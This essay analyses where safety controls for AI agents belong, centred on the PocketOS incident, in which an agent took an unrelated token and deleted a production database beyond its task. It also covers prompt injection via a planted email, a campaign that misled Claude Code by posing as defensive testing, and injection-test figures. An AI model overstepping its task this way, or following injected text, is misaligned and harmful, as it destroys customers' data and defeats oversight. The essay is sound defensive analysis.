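# Where AI agent safety controls should sit: with model providers, in tool protocols or in the services that carry out actions

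## The parties between a model and its effects, and how to compare them

An AI agent is an AI model that software runs in a loop with tools, so that the model's outputs cause actions. For example, an agent can cancel a hotel booking, while a chatbot can only explain how to do it. Several organisations stand between the model's output and the cancelled booking, and most of them could stop an action that nobody wanted. Engineers, companies and lawyers disagree about which organisation should be responsible for stopping such actions, and about who should pay when none of them stops a harmful one.

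The disagreement has become practical. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked an agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped somebody else. Responsibility for something like that can fall on the company that made the model, the cloud company that hosted it, the business that customised the agent or the user who set the task. Little was at stake in a gym. But in the summer of 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute each reported agents that had gone beyond their intended limits, in some cases into other companies' systems, as NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* recounts. (Those agents ran with reduced safeguards.)

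### One request, from the user to the hotel

In an invented example, a traveller types "cancel my Lisbon hotel on the 14th" into a travel assistant. The assistant is a host application, the software that runs the model in a loop, gives it tools and holds its context. Developers also call this a harness. Cursor, Claude Code and Codex are host applications for programmers. The host adds a list of the available tools to her request and sends everything to the model provider, the company that trains the model and usually serves it, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

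The provider receives all the text that the host sends, including any emails and web pages the agent has read. It can refuse by training the model to decline certain requests, screening the text with a second program that cuts off a bad answer, or closing a customer's account. But it can't see the hotel's records. If the model proposes to cancel booking 4471, the provider can compare that number with the text it received, but it can't check whether the text itself is mistaken or forged. The provider is not involved at all when the host runs an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run without its maker's supervision.

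The model's answer is only a proposal, a line of structured text with the name of a tool and a booking number. The host determines what happens to it. Many hosts reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard whose architecture has the host keep the full conversation, enforce security policies and handle the user's consent. The host can therefore hold the call and ask the traveller to confirm it, which no party further along can do as easily. But the host's maker cannot know what the call will do inside the hotel's system, where booking 4471 may cover one room or a wedding party's twenty rooms.

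People easily overlook the host as a separate place for controls because the model provider often owns it, as Anthropic does with Claude Code and OpenAI with Codex. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a working paper from the Institute for Law & AI, uses Google as its example of a company with several roles (cloud provider, data supplier, model developer, deployer of applications) and recommends that policymakers regulate each role the same way, whoever performs it. That seems right for agents too, since different roles allow different controls. Anthropic can screen every customer's text because it provides the model, and can withhold a tool where it also makes the host.

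The host reaches the hotel through a tool protocol, a shared standard for how host applications discover and call tools. The most widely used is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024 and the Agentic AI Foundation now governs. Because a protocol is a document, its maintainers can tell programmers to ask for consent, but they can't monitor or refuse transactions. According to the specification, Model Context Protocol (2025), MCP cannot enforce its security principles at the protocol level, so the people who build with it are responsible for doing so.

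One of those people runs the MCP server, the program that offers the hotel's tools to the host, and he can refuse a call. By design, he receives only the call and the context it needs, since servers should not read the whole conversation or see into other servers. This protects the traveller's privacy, but it also means he cannot tell what she asked for. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) describes a flight booking in which the booking system is itself the server. Sometimes an unrelated party supplies the server instead. The paper also records an unofficial server for the email service Postmark that silently copied every sent message to attackers.

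The last party is the executing service, the system where the action takes effect. Here it is the hotel's reservation system, but it could also be a cloud host, shop, bank or code repository. It receives a request to cancel booking 4471 along with an access token, a string that the service accepts as proof of permission from whoever presents it. Each token has a scope, the list of operations it permits. The hotel can refuse the request if the token is invalid or its scope does not include cancellation. It can also write to the guest for confirmation, or keep the booking recoverable for a day. The hotel's records show what booking 4471 is and what the guest would lose by cancelling, but not what she told the agent. The hotel receives the same request and token whether she wanted the cancellation or the agent made it up, and it may not know that an agent sent the request.

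The deployer is the person or organisation that puts the agent to work and gives it access. The traveller is her own deployer, but in a business it would be the firm, which chooses the host and the token's scope before the agent acts.

Some of these powers to refuse are firmer than others. An enforcement point is a place where someone can refuse an action whatever the model decides. A confirmation box in the host is an enforcement point if the agent has no other route to the hotel, but the model's training is not, because it works by changing what the model decides. NVIDIA's engineers draw the line more strictly, treating the model and the whole harness as advisory. They argue that software users can modify cannot reliably guard against its own modification, and they want every high-impact effect to be checked in the system that performs it. NVIDIA has an interest in this conclusion because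 it makes OpenShell, a product for running agents inside such limits. The reasoning holds up without the product, but enforcement doesn't ensure that the policy is right. As NVIDIA concedes, infrastructure enforces whatever policy somebody wrote, including a wrong one.

An attacker could plant a sentence in an email that the agent reads to find the traveller's booking, saying that completing any cancellation requires cancelling all other reservations as well. This is prompt injection, text placed in material an agent reads that the agent then follows as if it were an instruction. If the agent follows it, several hotels and an airline receive well-formed requests with valid tokens and have almost no sign that anything is wrong. The provider might catch the planted sentence, because the email passes through its computers, and the host might ask the traveller about the extra cancellations. If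 the agent instead misreads a date and picks the wrong booking, no text looks suspicious, and the hotel is the party that can see that twenty rooms are about to be cancelled.

*Mapping AI Policy* states as a general principle that interventions close to the model are blunter and those close to the use have more context. This is about half right for agents, because parties closer to the service that carries out an action have more information about its consequences but less about what the user wanted.

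### Three older ideas

In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) considered a similar problem in network design, which was how to decide which functions belong inside a network and which belong in the programs at its ends. Their main example is moving a file from computer A to computer B undamaged. The disk may return bad data, a program may miscopy it, the network may lose a packet, or either machine may crash. A perfectly reliable network would prevent only the network faults. The program at B therefore still has to read the finished copy back from its disk, compute a checksum (a short number derived from the contents) and send it to A for comparison. With that check in place, a more reliable network saves some retries but doesn't make the transfer more correct.

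Applied to agents, the argument counts against relying on the protocol in the middle. A tool call that returns "success" is much like the delivery receipts of the ARPANET, the forerunner of the Internet. Saltzer and colleagues explain that those receipts were of little use to applications, which needed confirmation that the other side had acted on the message.

Beyond that, the end-to-end argument gives limited guidance. Both ends of a file transfer share one standard of correctness, but a cancellation has at least two, since the traveller must want it and the hotel must allow it, and the information needed to check each is at a different end. Saltzer and colleagues call the argument a guideline and warn that finding the right end points takes care. They also make an exception for ends that misbehave, accepting encryption by the network as an additional barrier where a user or program might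 deliberately leak information. An agent under prompt injection is that sort of end. Rickard notes in *The End-to-End Principle in System Design* that Clark returned to the subject in 2000, when the Internet had many users who might not have others' interests at heart.

The second idea concerns a trustworthy program that someone misdirects. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The staff had given a compiler (a program that translates source code for the machine) permission to write files in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, and the debugging output overwrote the company's billing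 records.

Hardy looks for a faulty line of code and finds none. The problem was that the compiler held authority from two sources, the staff and the user, and had no way to keep them apart. Tymshare first added a command for switching between the two, but then found programs that needed more than two. Hardy prefers capabilities, tokens that each name one object and authorise its use. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to pass on. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capabilities and access control systems are fundamentally different, so the choice between them affects more than notation.

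*Security Like It's 1977* (Semgrep, 2026) predicts that agents will multiply such deputies. The traveller's agent fits the description closely, since it carries her token and takes direction from anyone whose text it reads. Hardy's remedy would put the control with whoever issues the tokens, normally the executing service. If the agent had held only a token that could cancel booking 4471 and do nothing else, the planted sentence would have been harmless. But somebody has to work out which capabilities a task needs before the agent starts on it. Hardy's compiler needed two files, whereas an agent told to "sort out my trip" might need any of thirty bookings, and a deployer who grants access to all thirty has largely recreated the Tymshare compiler's problem. Capabilities also don't stop an agent from misusing the right one, for instance by cancelling a booking that the traveller had only asked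 about.

Neither idea settles who should pay. The debate borrows the concept of the least-cost avoider, the party that could have prevented a harm most cheaply, from the economics of accident law. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed it in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998) explain that it suits accidents that the injurer, the victim or some third party could each have prevented alone. If bargaining cost nothing, these parties would arrange among themselves for the cheapest avoider to take care. Because bargaining does have a cost, courts should put the loss on that party directly. When nobody knows who the cheapest avoider is, *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) proposes putting the loss on whoever can most easily strike a deal with that party.

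Writers on AI have drawn opposite conclusions from this test. Maarten Herbosch, writing for Lawfare in December 2025, picks the developer, who controls training, design and safeguards and can spread the cost through prices. Jack Solowey, writing for the Cato Institute in April 2024, picks the firm that uses the model, at least for breaches of securities law, because such a firm can have its own compliance team. Herbosch and Solowey could both be right, since they are partly discussing different harms. Segal (2026), in *The Cheapest Cost Avoider is Dead*, argues that the test fails in layered systems because it tends to put liability on the visible human, such as the doctor or the driver, who has no real control over the risk. Segal would instead hold liable whoever is best placed to observe and govern that risk at scale. The 1972 fallback doesn't obviously fix the test either, because a provider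 can bargain with the hosts that buy from it but often has no contract with a hotel.

Incentives are also a problem. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa (2007), in *Least-Cost Avoidance*, model accidents that either of two parties could prevent, where neither knows the other's costs. Care by one party lowers the chance that either will have to pay, so each has some reason to rely on the other, and both take too little care. A hotel chain and a model provider that each expect the other to catch bad cancellations are in roughly this position. In the model, fines for skipping a precaution solve this problem because they are due whether or not an accident follows. This result assumes an ideal regulator and ignores possible capture by industry.

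Coleman (2005), in *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*, makes the more basic objection that Calabresi replaced the question of whether one person should compensate another for a harm with the question of what society should do about accidents, and that Calabresi's book is weakest on justice and fairness. The person who lost a place in that Australian fitness class may not care much about who could have prevented it most cheaply.

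### Four questions

Put together, these ideas suggest what to ask of any case in which an agent did harm or could have:

- Who could have acted? That means a party with a control on the path and enough knowledge to use it.
- Who had reason to act, because the loss would reach them or the safeguard would pay?
- What did the existing controls leave uncovered?
- Who answered for the loss?

The answer may be a different party for each question. In the fitness class case, if the allegation is right, the operator of the booking system could have fixed the flaw that the agent used, the user stood to gain from it, and the loss fell on a person with no control over any part of the chain. Lawmakers and industry bodies can sometimes change who has reason to act by changing who pays. Card networks did this with the liability shift, a rule that moves the cost of a loss to the party that failed to adopt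 a given safeguard.

### What two controls leave uncovered

A control's coverage, *c*, is the share of harmful actions that pass through it. If the control stops a share *d* of those actions, it stops *cd* of all harmful actions and leaves 1 − *cd*. The numbers from here on are invented.

Suppose a model provider's control covers 80% of harmful actions, because the other 20% come from open-weight models, and stops 95% of those it covers. Out of 100 harmful actions, it covers 80 and stops 76. The other 24 get through, 4 because the control missed them and 20 because it didn't cover them. Suppose also that half of all harmful actions arrive at executing services with a good check, which stops 99% of them. That check alone would let 50.5 of the 100 through.

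With both in place, the result depends on which actions each one covers.

| How the two coverages overlap | Harmful actions left |
|---|---|
| Independently: the services cover half of what the provider covers and half of what it does not | 12.1% |
| The services cover only actions that the provider already covers | 21.5% |
| The services cover everything that the provider does not, plus some of the rest | 2.7% |

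The figure for the independent case is 0.24 × 0.505. In the 21.5% case, 20 of the 100 actions face no control, another 1.5 get past the provider's control and face none at the service, and a negligible number get past both. The controls and their detection rates are the same in every row, but the worst arrangement lets through almost eight times as many actions as the best.

Better detection barely helps with this. In the 21.5% case, 20 actions would still get through even if both controls were perfect. Extending the services' control to half of those 20, at its old detection rate, would cut the total from 21.5 to 11.6. Saltzer and colleagues describe a real case of the same mistake. A network at M.I.T. ran a checksum on every hop between gateways, and programmers took this to mean that the network was reliable. But nothing protected the data inside a gateway, and even flawless checksums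 on the hops would not have changed that. One gateway began to swap a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes. The source files of an operating system passed through it repeatedly, and their owners had to correct them by hand against old printed listings.

The weakest assumption is that the controls fail independently. A person who wants to do harm can choose an open-weight model and then look for a service that checks nothing, so the gaps will tend to coincide in the most dangerous cases. The arithmetic also gives a lost hotel room the same weight as a lost company database, and it leaves out the harm of refusing actions that people wanted.

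Overlap also matters when looking for the least-cost avoider. Where two controls cover the same actions, either could prevent most of the losses, so it makes sense to ask which is cheaper. But the provider cannot stop the 20 actions that never reach it, however much it spends, so a rule that made it pay for every loss would not lead to any extra checking of those actions.

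## The PocketOS database deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle assignments. The agent ran in the host application Cursor and used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The cloud provider Railway hosted the database. No attacker or prompt injection was involved, and none of the four companies wanted the deletion or stopped it.

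### The deletion and the recovery

Most of the detail comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, posted the following weekend. By his account, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system where developers test changes before customers see them. It ran into a credential mismatch (a key or password that didn't match) and tried to fix this by deleting a Railway volume, the virtual disk that holds a database's files.

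The agent needed an access token to do that, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains with Railway's command-line program, and he didn't know that it also permitted deletions. The agent used it in a single request to Railway's API, the interface through which other programs send Railway instructions. The request contained the operation "volumeDelete" and the ID of a volume. Nine seconds later the production data was gone, along with the backups that Railway kept in the same volume. The newest copy PocketOS could restore by itself was three months old.

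On Saturday morning people came to collect their cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from Stripe payments, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover anything. Then Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, intervened, and the company restored the data within 30 minutes. Both men confirm this in 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026). The recovery was apparently complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

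Reports differ on when the deletion happened and on what lasted 30 hours. 6abc's wording implies Saturday 25 April, but Crane places the deletion on Friday afternoon, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* gives 24 April. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* mentions a 30-hour outage. That looks like a misreading, since Crane wrote that he had waited 30 hours for an answer from Railway. At the end of his post, he reported that his customers were working again from the old backup, with large gaps in their records.

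### What rests on whose word

Railway's own account, Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms the central facts: the agent found a token on the user's machine, the token gave access to the whole account, and the API deleted the volume at once. Crane is the only source for the agent's task, the token's original purpose and the trouble at the rental firms. He published the deletion command but no log of the session.

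There is even less evidence for the agent's reasons. When Crane asked it to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume, and had violated every principle it was given. Crane calls this a confession. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* recommends some skepticism because some of the details come from the chatbot itself. That seems right, since a model asked to explain its actions will write a plausible answer, which may not match whatever produced the earlier command.

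The "confession" is also weaker evidence of broken rules than Crane thinks. The agent quoted only one rule on destructive actions, and it concerns git, the program programmers use to track versions of their code. A ban on destructive git commands doesn't clearly cover a request to a cloud host.

### What each company could have done

Anthropic's part is the hardest to judge. Its model generated the command as text, but a volume's ID doesn't show whether the volume holds live data. A clearer sign of trouble was that the agent took a token from an unrelated file to do something nobody had asked for. A provider can train a model against such conduct or monitor for it, though this sometimes blocks work that users want. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Anthropic or Cursor when it reported the recovery, and Crane left the question of the model's responsibility for a later post.

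Cursor could have held the command and asked for approval. A bug report on its forum, *Allow list disappears unless you choose sandbox*, lists three settings it offered around the time of the incident: ask before every command, run commands in a sandbox (a walled-off part of the machine) with a list of approved commands as the fallback, or run everything. Crane doesn't say which one was on. Under the first, somebody would have had to approve the deletion. But the user who filed the report found that setting too annoying and the third unsafe, and wanted to bypass the sandbox because so many things failed in it. The drawback of requiring approval is mostly the time it takes users, and they can choose not to require it.

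Cursor has since changed these settings, though its changelog does not link the changes to PocketOS. *Run Modes*, a page in Cursor's documentation, describes "Auto-review", the recommended default since 29 May. In this mode, approved commands run immediately, others run in the sandbox where possible, and a small second model reviews the rest. The sandbox allows network access only to listed addresses, and the default list does not include Railway's. The PocketOS request would probably have failed in the sandbox, and if the agent had tried again outside it, the second model would have reviewed the attempt.

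That is an improvement, though Cursor said in an earlier version of the same page that Auto-review is not a security boundary, because the reviewing model makes mistakes. Another protection stops the agent from deleting files automatically, but it covers only files on the user's machine, and the PocketOS agent deleted none of those. Since 1 October users can also require approval before the agent reads anything outside the project folder, but by default it can still do so without approval.

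Railway already had a safeguard that would have made the deletion harmless. When a customer deleted a volume through its website, Railway waited 48 hours before destroying the data, and the customer could cancel during that time. Deletions through the API skipped the wait. Railway's staff knew about the difference because another customer had run into it eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. In *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) describes finding two volumes attached to one database and deleting the wrong one through the API while trying to resolve the conflict. A Railway employee replied that API deletions were immediate and permanent, that the documentation said so, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the website. The thread does not mention any recovery of the data.

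Railway extended the delay to the API within a week of Crane's post spreading, and cited the incident as the reason in its *Changelog #0288* (2026). The cost must have been small, since the mechanism already existed and the extra storage is cheap. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* lists bucket storage at $0.015 per gigabyte-month. At that rate, keeping 100 GB for two more days costs about ten cents, or a dollar if volumes cost ten times as much. Railway's reason to act changed between 13 April and the end of the month, because the first loss affected one customer with no audience, while the second was widely discussed online and publicly linked to Railway.

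The two companies disagree about Railway's tokens, and each is partly right. Crane writes that every token is effectively all-powerful. Abdelwahab replies that tokens limited to one workspace or project existed, but concedes that the easiest option led to a token with more access than the work required. Cooper emphasized the customer's role, telling ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" had a token with full permissions.

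In December 2026, the token types in Railway's *Public API* still differ by where a token works (the account, a workspace or one environment of a project), not by which operations it allows. Even a token limited to the production environment might therefore have deleted the database. Railway has, however, made tokens easier to supervise. *Changelog #0315* (2026) explains that until November only the person who created a workspace token could see or revoke it, and that administrators now can too.

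PocketOS could have kept the token out of the file, used one with narrower permissions, or stored a recent copy of its data somewhere else. Crane says nothing warned him about the token, and Railway more or less accepts this. The missing copy is harder to excuse, because Crane himself cites the line in Railway's documentation saying that wiping a volume deletes its backups. For a 50 GB database (an invented figure), fourteen daily copies in a Railway bucket would cost $10.50 a month, and setting up a script would take some hours. Crane addresses all five of his demands for change to vendors.

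Of the four, Railway looks like the least-cost avoider for this loss. PocketOS's precautions would also have required little effort, but each customer would have to take them separately, while Railway could protect all its customers with one change to its API.

The agent sent its request directly to Railway's API, not through the tool protocol, MCP, so no MCP rule could have caught it. Abdelwahab recommends Railway's own MCP server as the safer route because the user signs in through a browser, chooses which projects to share and leaves no token on disk. He overstates the protection when he says the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue, since an agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong project. The server also doesn't protect against the misuse of an old token still stored in a file.

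### The argument for deciding below the model

Crane concluded that a system prompt, the standing instructions that a host gives the model, is only advisory, and that enforcement has to happen in the API, the token system and the code that carries out deletions. NVIDIA's security teams published a similar argument in August 2026, saying that both the model and the host should be treated as advisory. In their scheme, the model and the host propose an action, and the environment applies a fixed policy that always produces the same decision for the same request in the same state.

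Several design rules follow from this. No model or host may grant itself authority. Credentials should be narrow in scope, short-lived, easy to withdraw and preferably out of the agent's reach. A warning signal, such as a score for unusual behaviour, may reduce what an agent is allowed to do but never increase it. Controls must apply whether or not the agent chooses to call them.

NVIDIA also sorts agents' work into four levels of risk. An agent that writes code in a test environment with disposable data belongs to the lowest level and gets no production credentials. An agent that changes production systems belongs to the third, where NVIDIA wants independent checks, access limited to the task, and a person's approval for high-impact actions. The PocketOS agent was doing work from the lowest level but accidentally had more power than NVIDIA would give an agent at the third.

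"The environment" covers two different places here, though. One is the runtime, a closed-off space on the deployer's side where the agent runs, such as NVIDIA's own product OpenShell. A runtime could have hidden the token file from the agent and blocked the connection to Railway, but only if PocketOS had installed it and set it up well. The other is Railway, where a check applies to every request, whichever model and host it comes from. Railway's check therefore covers deletions on Railway much better than a runtime does, but it doesn't cover anything else the agent might do.

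### A valid token and a permitted call

The main difficulty for a control at Railway's end is that a mistaken request looks the same as an intended one, as it did to the hotel with booking 4471. Abdelwahab writes that the API carried out the call as it would have for any script. The customer who lost his data on 13 April did want to delete a volume, and he might well have said yes if Railway had asked him to confirm.

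Railway can't easily treat agents as a separate class either. Its page for coding agents offers a one-command set-up that leaves the agent signed in as the user. Railway's records then list actions under the user's account, whether a person or an agent chose the command.

Crane proposes requiring a person to confirm deletions in a way that an agent can't complete by itself. A text message or an email would work, as long as the agent can't read it. He also suggests making the user type the volume's name, but an agent could do that. Requiring a text message for every deletion would break the automated scripts that Railway's customers use to create and delete resources through the API with nobody present to respond. Railway could reasonably require confirmation only for volumes attached to a running production service, which it can identify without knowing the intent behind a request.

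### Remedies that need no knowledge of intent

Some safeguards work whether or not the service can tell if a request is a mistake. A token that could only change domains would have prevented the PocketOS deletion. *Scopes for API Tokens* shows that DigitalOcean, a rival host, already lets customers limit a token to a specific action on a specific type of resource. But a narrow scope wouldn't have helped on 13 April, because that customer needed permission to delete volumes and deleted the wrong one.

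Reversible deletion would have rescued both. Customers don't have to do anything in advance, and their scripts work as before. But it covers only the operations somebody thought to include. Abdelwahab wrote that this issue couldn't happen again after the change. On 7 May a customer replaced a volume and lost everything on it. In *Production Data Loss* (muckenhammer-create, 2026), he was told that the 48-hour period applied if he had deleted the volume but not if he had wiped it. In September another customer reported empty tables in a database whose volume was intact. Railway's automated reply in *Volume data loss* attributed this to a fault inside the database, where the undo doesn't apply.

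The length of the window also matters. Crane noticed within minutes, but a 48-hour window that starts on a Friday afternoon ends on Sunday afternoon, before many offices reopen.

Separate backups cover more kinds of loss than either of these, because they don't depend on how the data disappeared. Google Cloud stores backups independently of the volume, so a customer can restore them after the volume is gone, according to its *About backups*. Railway now delays the deletion of both a volume and its backups, but wiping a volume still deletes all its backups, according to Railway's *Backups*. Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site for its own purposes. These probably saved PocketOS, but the replies in the other three cases suggest that customers can't count on them. A second copy in the same Railway account isn't fully separate either, because an account-wide token may also reach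 it.

Rate and spending limits, which NVIDIA recommends for agents connected to outside services, would not have prevented the deletion, because the agent needed only one request. Railway allows its Pro customers 50 requests a second and 10,000 an hour. Such limits are better suited to stopping an agent that repeats an action many times, such as renting servers in a loop or deleting a thousand records one by one.

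| Loss on Railway in 2026 | Token limited to the task | 48-hour undo for deleted volumes | Recent copy outside Railway | Rate limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 April: customer deletes the wrong volume | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 24 April: PocketOS agent deletes a volume | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 7 May: customer replaces a volume | No | Only if he deleted it and did not wipe it | Yes | No |
| September: tables empty, volume intact | Unknown | No | Yes | Unknown |

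The outside copy works best of the remedies compared here, although it lacks any changes made since the last backup. Each customer has to set it up alone, and at least two of these four apparently had not. So there's a good case for services to make deletion reversible by default and for customers to keep a copy elsewhere anyway.

### When the executing service is the weak point

All of this assumes that the executing service applies its own rules correctly, which Railway failed to do six months after the PocketOS incident. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker escaped from the Railway system that builds customers' programs and took a credential that the build servers used. Railway had meant this credential to authorise only build work, but an internal scheduling system accepted it as a trusted client's credential. This was much the same fault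 as in April, when a token that Crane had made for domains also allowed database deletion.

The consequences were far wider. The attacker obtained and decrypted stored settings, including secrets, from as many as 100,000 customer workspaces, and Railway had to cancel every user session and token. An alert about unusual API calls reached an engineer about six and a half hours after the first break-in. A warning that late is still useful when a deletion can be reversed for two days, but it is much less useful against theft. Nobody can undo the copying of a password, so the customers had to replace theirs.

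## Safeguards run by the model providers

A safeguard in the model applies wherever people use the model, whereas Railway's 48-hour undo protects only Railway's customers. One change by Anthropic could make agents less likely to repeat the PocketOS agent's conduct at every cloud host at once. That breadth is the best argument for putting controls with the provider. Anthropic and OpenAI train their models to rank instructions by source. They also screen text with classifiers, monitor accounts and close some of them, and can change or withdraw a whole model.

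### How the controls work

A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of any web page as one stream of text. Without special training, it can't reliably tell the user's command from one that a stranger typed into a hotel review. Providers therefore label each piece of text with its source and train the model to give some sources priority. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI rank the system prompt first, the user next and tool output last. Their training examples teach the model to follow a lower-ranked instruction that fits what the user wants, and to answer as if a conflicting one were absent.

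The second group of examples shows why the problem is hard. An agent that ignored everything in an email would be useless, because the email contains the booking number and perhaps a legitimate request to reply by Friday. Training gives the model a strong tendency to handle such cases correctly, but it doesn't enforce the correct choice.

The host also affects how a model handles harmful requests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (the company's report on its tests of the model) compares the model on claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, with the same model without a system prompt. The safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt improved the model's responses to harmful requests. Companies that build their own hosts write their own system prompts, which may not contain similar instructions.

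A classifier is a separate model that scores text as acceptable or not. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how Anthropic's researchers make one. They write rules about what to allow and forbid, have a language model generate many examples of each, and train the classifier on those examples. One classifier reads the input, and another reads the answer as it is generated and can stop it partway. A classifier is an enforcement point because it can do this regardless of what the main model decides, though it can make mistakes.

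In June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable 5 has safeguards that pass queries on some topics to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 runs without some of these safeguards. In Fable 5, they trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic says it tuned them conservatively to release the model "both safely and quickly", so they sometimes catch harmless requests.

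Most of the sessions such a classifier interrupts are probably harmless. Suppose one session in 10,000 is malicious (an invented figure) and the classifier interrupts 4% of sessions. A million sessions would then include 100 malicious ones, and the classifier would interrupt 40,000. Even if it caught 95 of the malicious sessions, more than 99% of the interrupted sessions would be harmless.

Those interruptions lower the model's test scores. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are also one model, but Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, which tests work on a computer's command line. The blogger paddo (2026) points out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that the cyber safeguards caused this gap on tasks unrelated to cyberattacks. Paddo adds that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests was against the older model that the safeguards switch to. So a control against misuse can leave an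 honest user's agent easier to attack.

Classifiers also cover only the topics they were trained on. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Cancelling twenty hotel rooms falls under neither topic, and deleting a database volume with a valid token doesn't look much like a cyberattack.

Account monitoring works more slowly, by looking for patterns across many conversations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that the company linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code against about thirty organisations, after telling the model that it was doing defensive testing. Anthropic noticed the activity in September 2025, and over ten days it closed the accounts it found and notified victims, but the group had already broken into a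 few of its targets. Anthropic could see that the attacks were connected, which none of the targets could easily have done. But a ban usually comes after some of the damage, and the banned user can try another provider.

Providers can also grant access based on who the customer is. Anthropic lets organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research apply for Mythos through verification programmes. This seems better than applying the same rules to everyone, because the same request can be an attack from one customer and routine work from another.

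Finally, since customers reach these models over the internet, a provider can replace or remove one for everybody at once. Paddo recounts that Fable 5 came back in July 2026 after an export ban. Nobody could have recalled a model that people had already downloaded. But any decline in a model's safety also reaches every customer. According to Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1, the model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models had.

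### What the injection tests measure

OpenAI distinguishes two attacks on instruction ranking. In direct prompt injection, the user tries to override higher-ranked instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the attack arrives through a tool, like the planted email in the traveller's example.

OpenAI generates test attacks with GPT-Red, a model trained through self-play and rewarded for finding attacks that work. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives results from August 2026. Direct attacks succeeded about 0.05% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. According to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, OpenAI reported in October that direct attacks succeeded 0.01% of the time against GPT-6 Sol and indirect attacks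 2.87% of the time. If the two sets of tests are comparable, the success rate of indirect attacks against Sol fell by about a quarter in two months. Indirect attacks still succeeded hundreds of times as often as direct ones against GPT-6 Sol.

TechRepublic cautions that these percentages are attack success rates in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in real use. That probability could be much lower for an ordinary user, since most emails contain no attack, and much higher for a targeted user, since an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 2.87% chance of success, twenty attempts would have a 44% chance of at least one success.

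Real attempts aren't independent, though, as Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 (the model in the PocketOS case) show. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without additional safeguards. If attempts were independent, at least one of 200 would almost always have succeeded. In the tests, at least one succeeded 78.6% of the time, so in some scenarios all 200 failed. With safeguards, the figure was 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded.

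The last result shows why quoting one number for a model can mislead, since the model was the same in both settings. All these figures probably also overstate how well the defence works, because attackers who can adapt to it generally do better than fixed tests suggest. Cross cites a real product with this kind of weakness, Microsoft 365 Copilot, where a flaw called EchoLeak meant that planted text could extract data without any action by the user.

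An attack success rate of 3% may be tolerable for an agent that summarises news, but the deployer of an agent that can pay invoices would want a safeguard that still works when an attack on the model succeeds.

### Fixed rules around the model

Researchers at Google DeepMind and their co-authors proposed one such arrangement, CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL limits what any model that reads untrusted text can affect, on the assumption that an attacker may well fool that model.

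Suppose the traveller asks her agent to find her Lisbon booking in her email and cancel it. Under CaMeL, one model receives only this request, not the email, and writes a short program that searches the inbox, extracts the booking number and calls the cancellation tool. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the number. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against written policies, and it can block the call or ask the user.

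A planted sentence about cancelling every other reservation now has no effect, because the model that reads it can't add steps to those already chosen by a model that never saw it. But a forged email could still supply the wrong booking number. CaMeL's tags allow a policy to guard against this, for example by accepting booking numbers only from the hotel's own address and otherwise asking the traveller to confirm. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities, and their aim is close to Hardy's.

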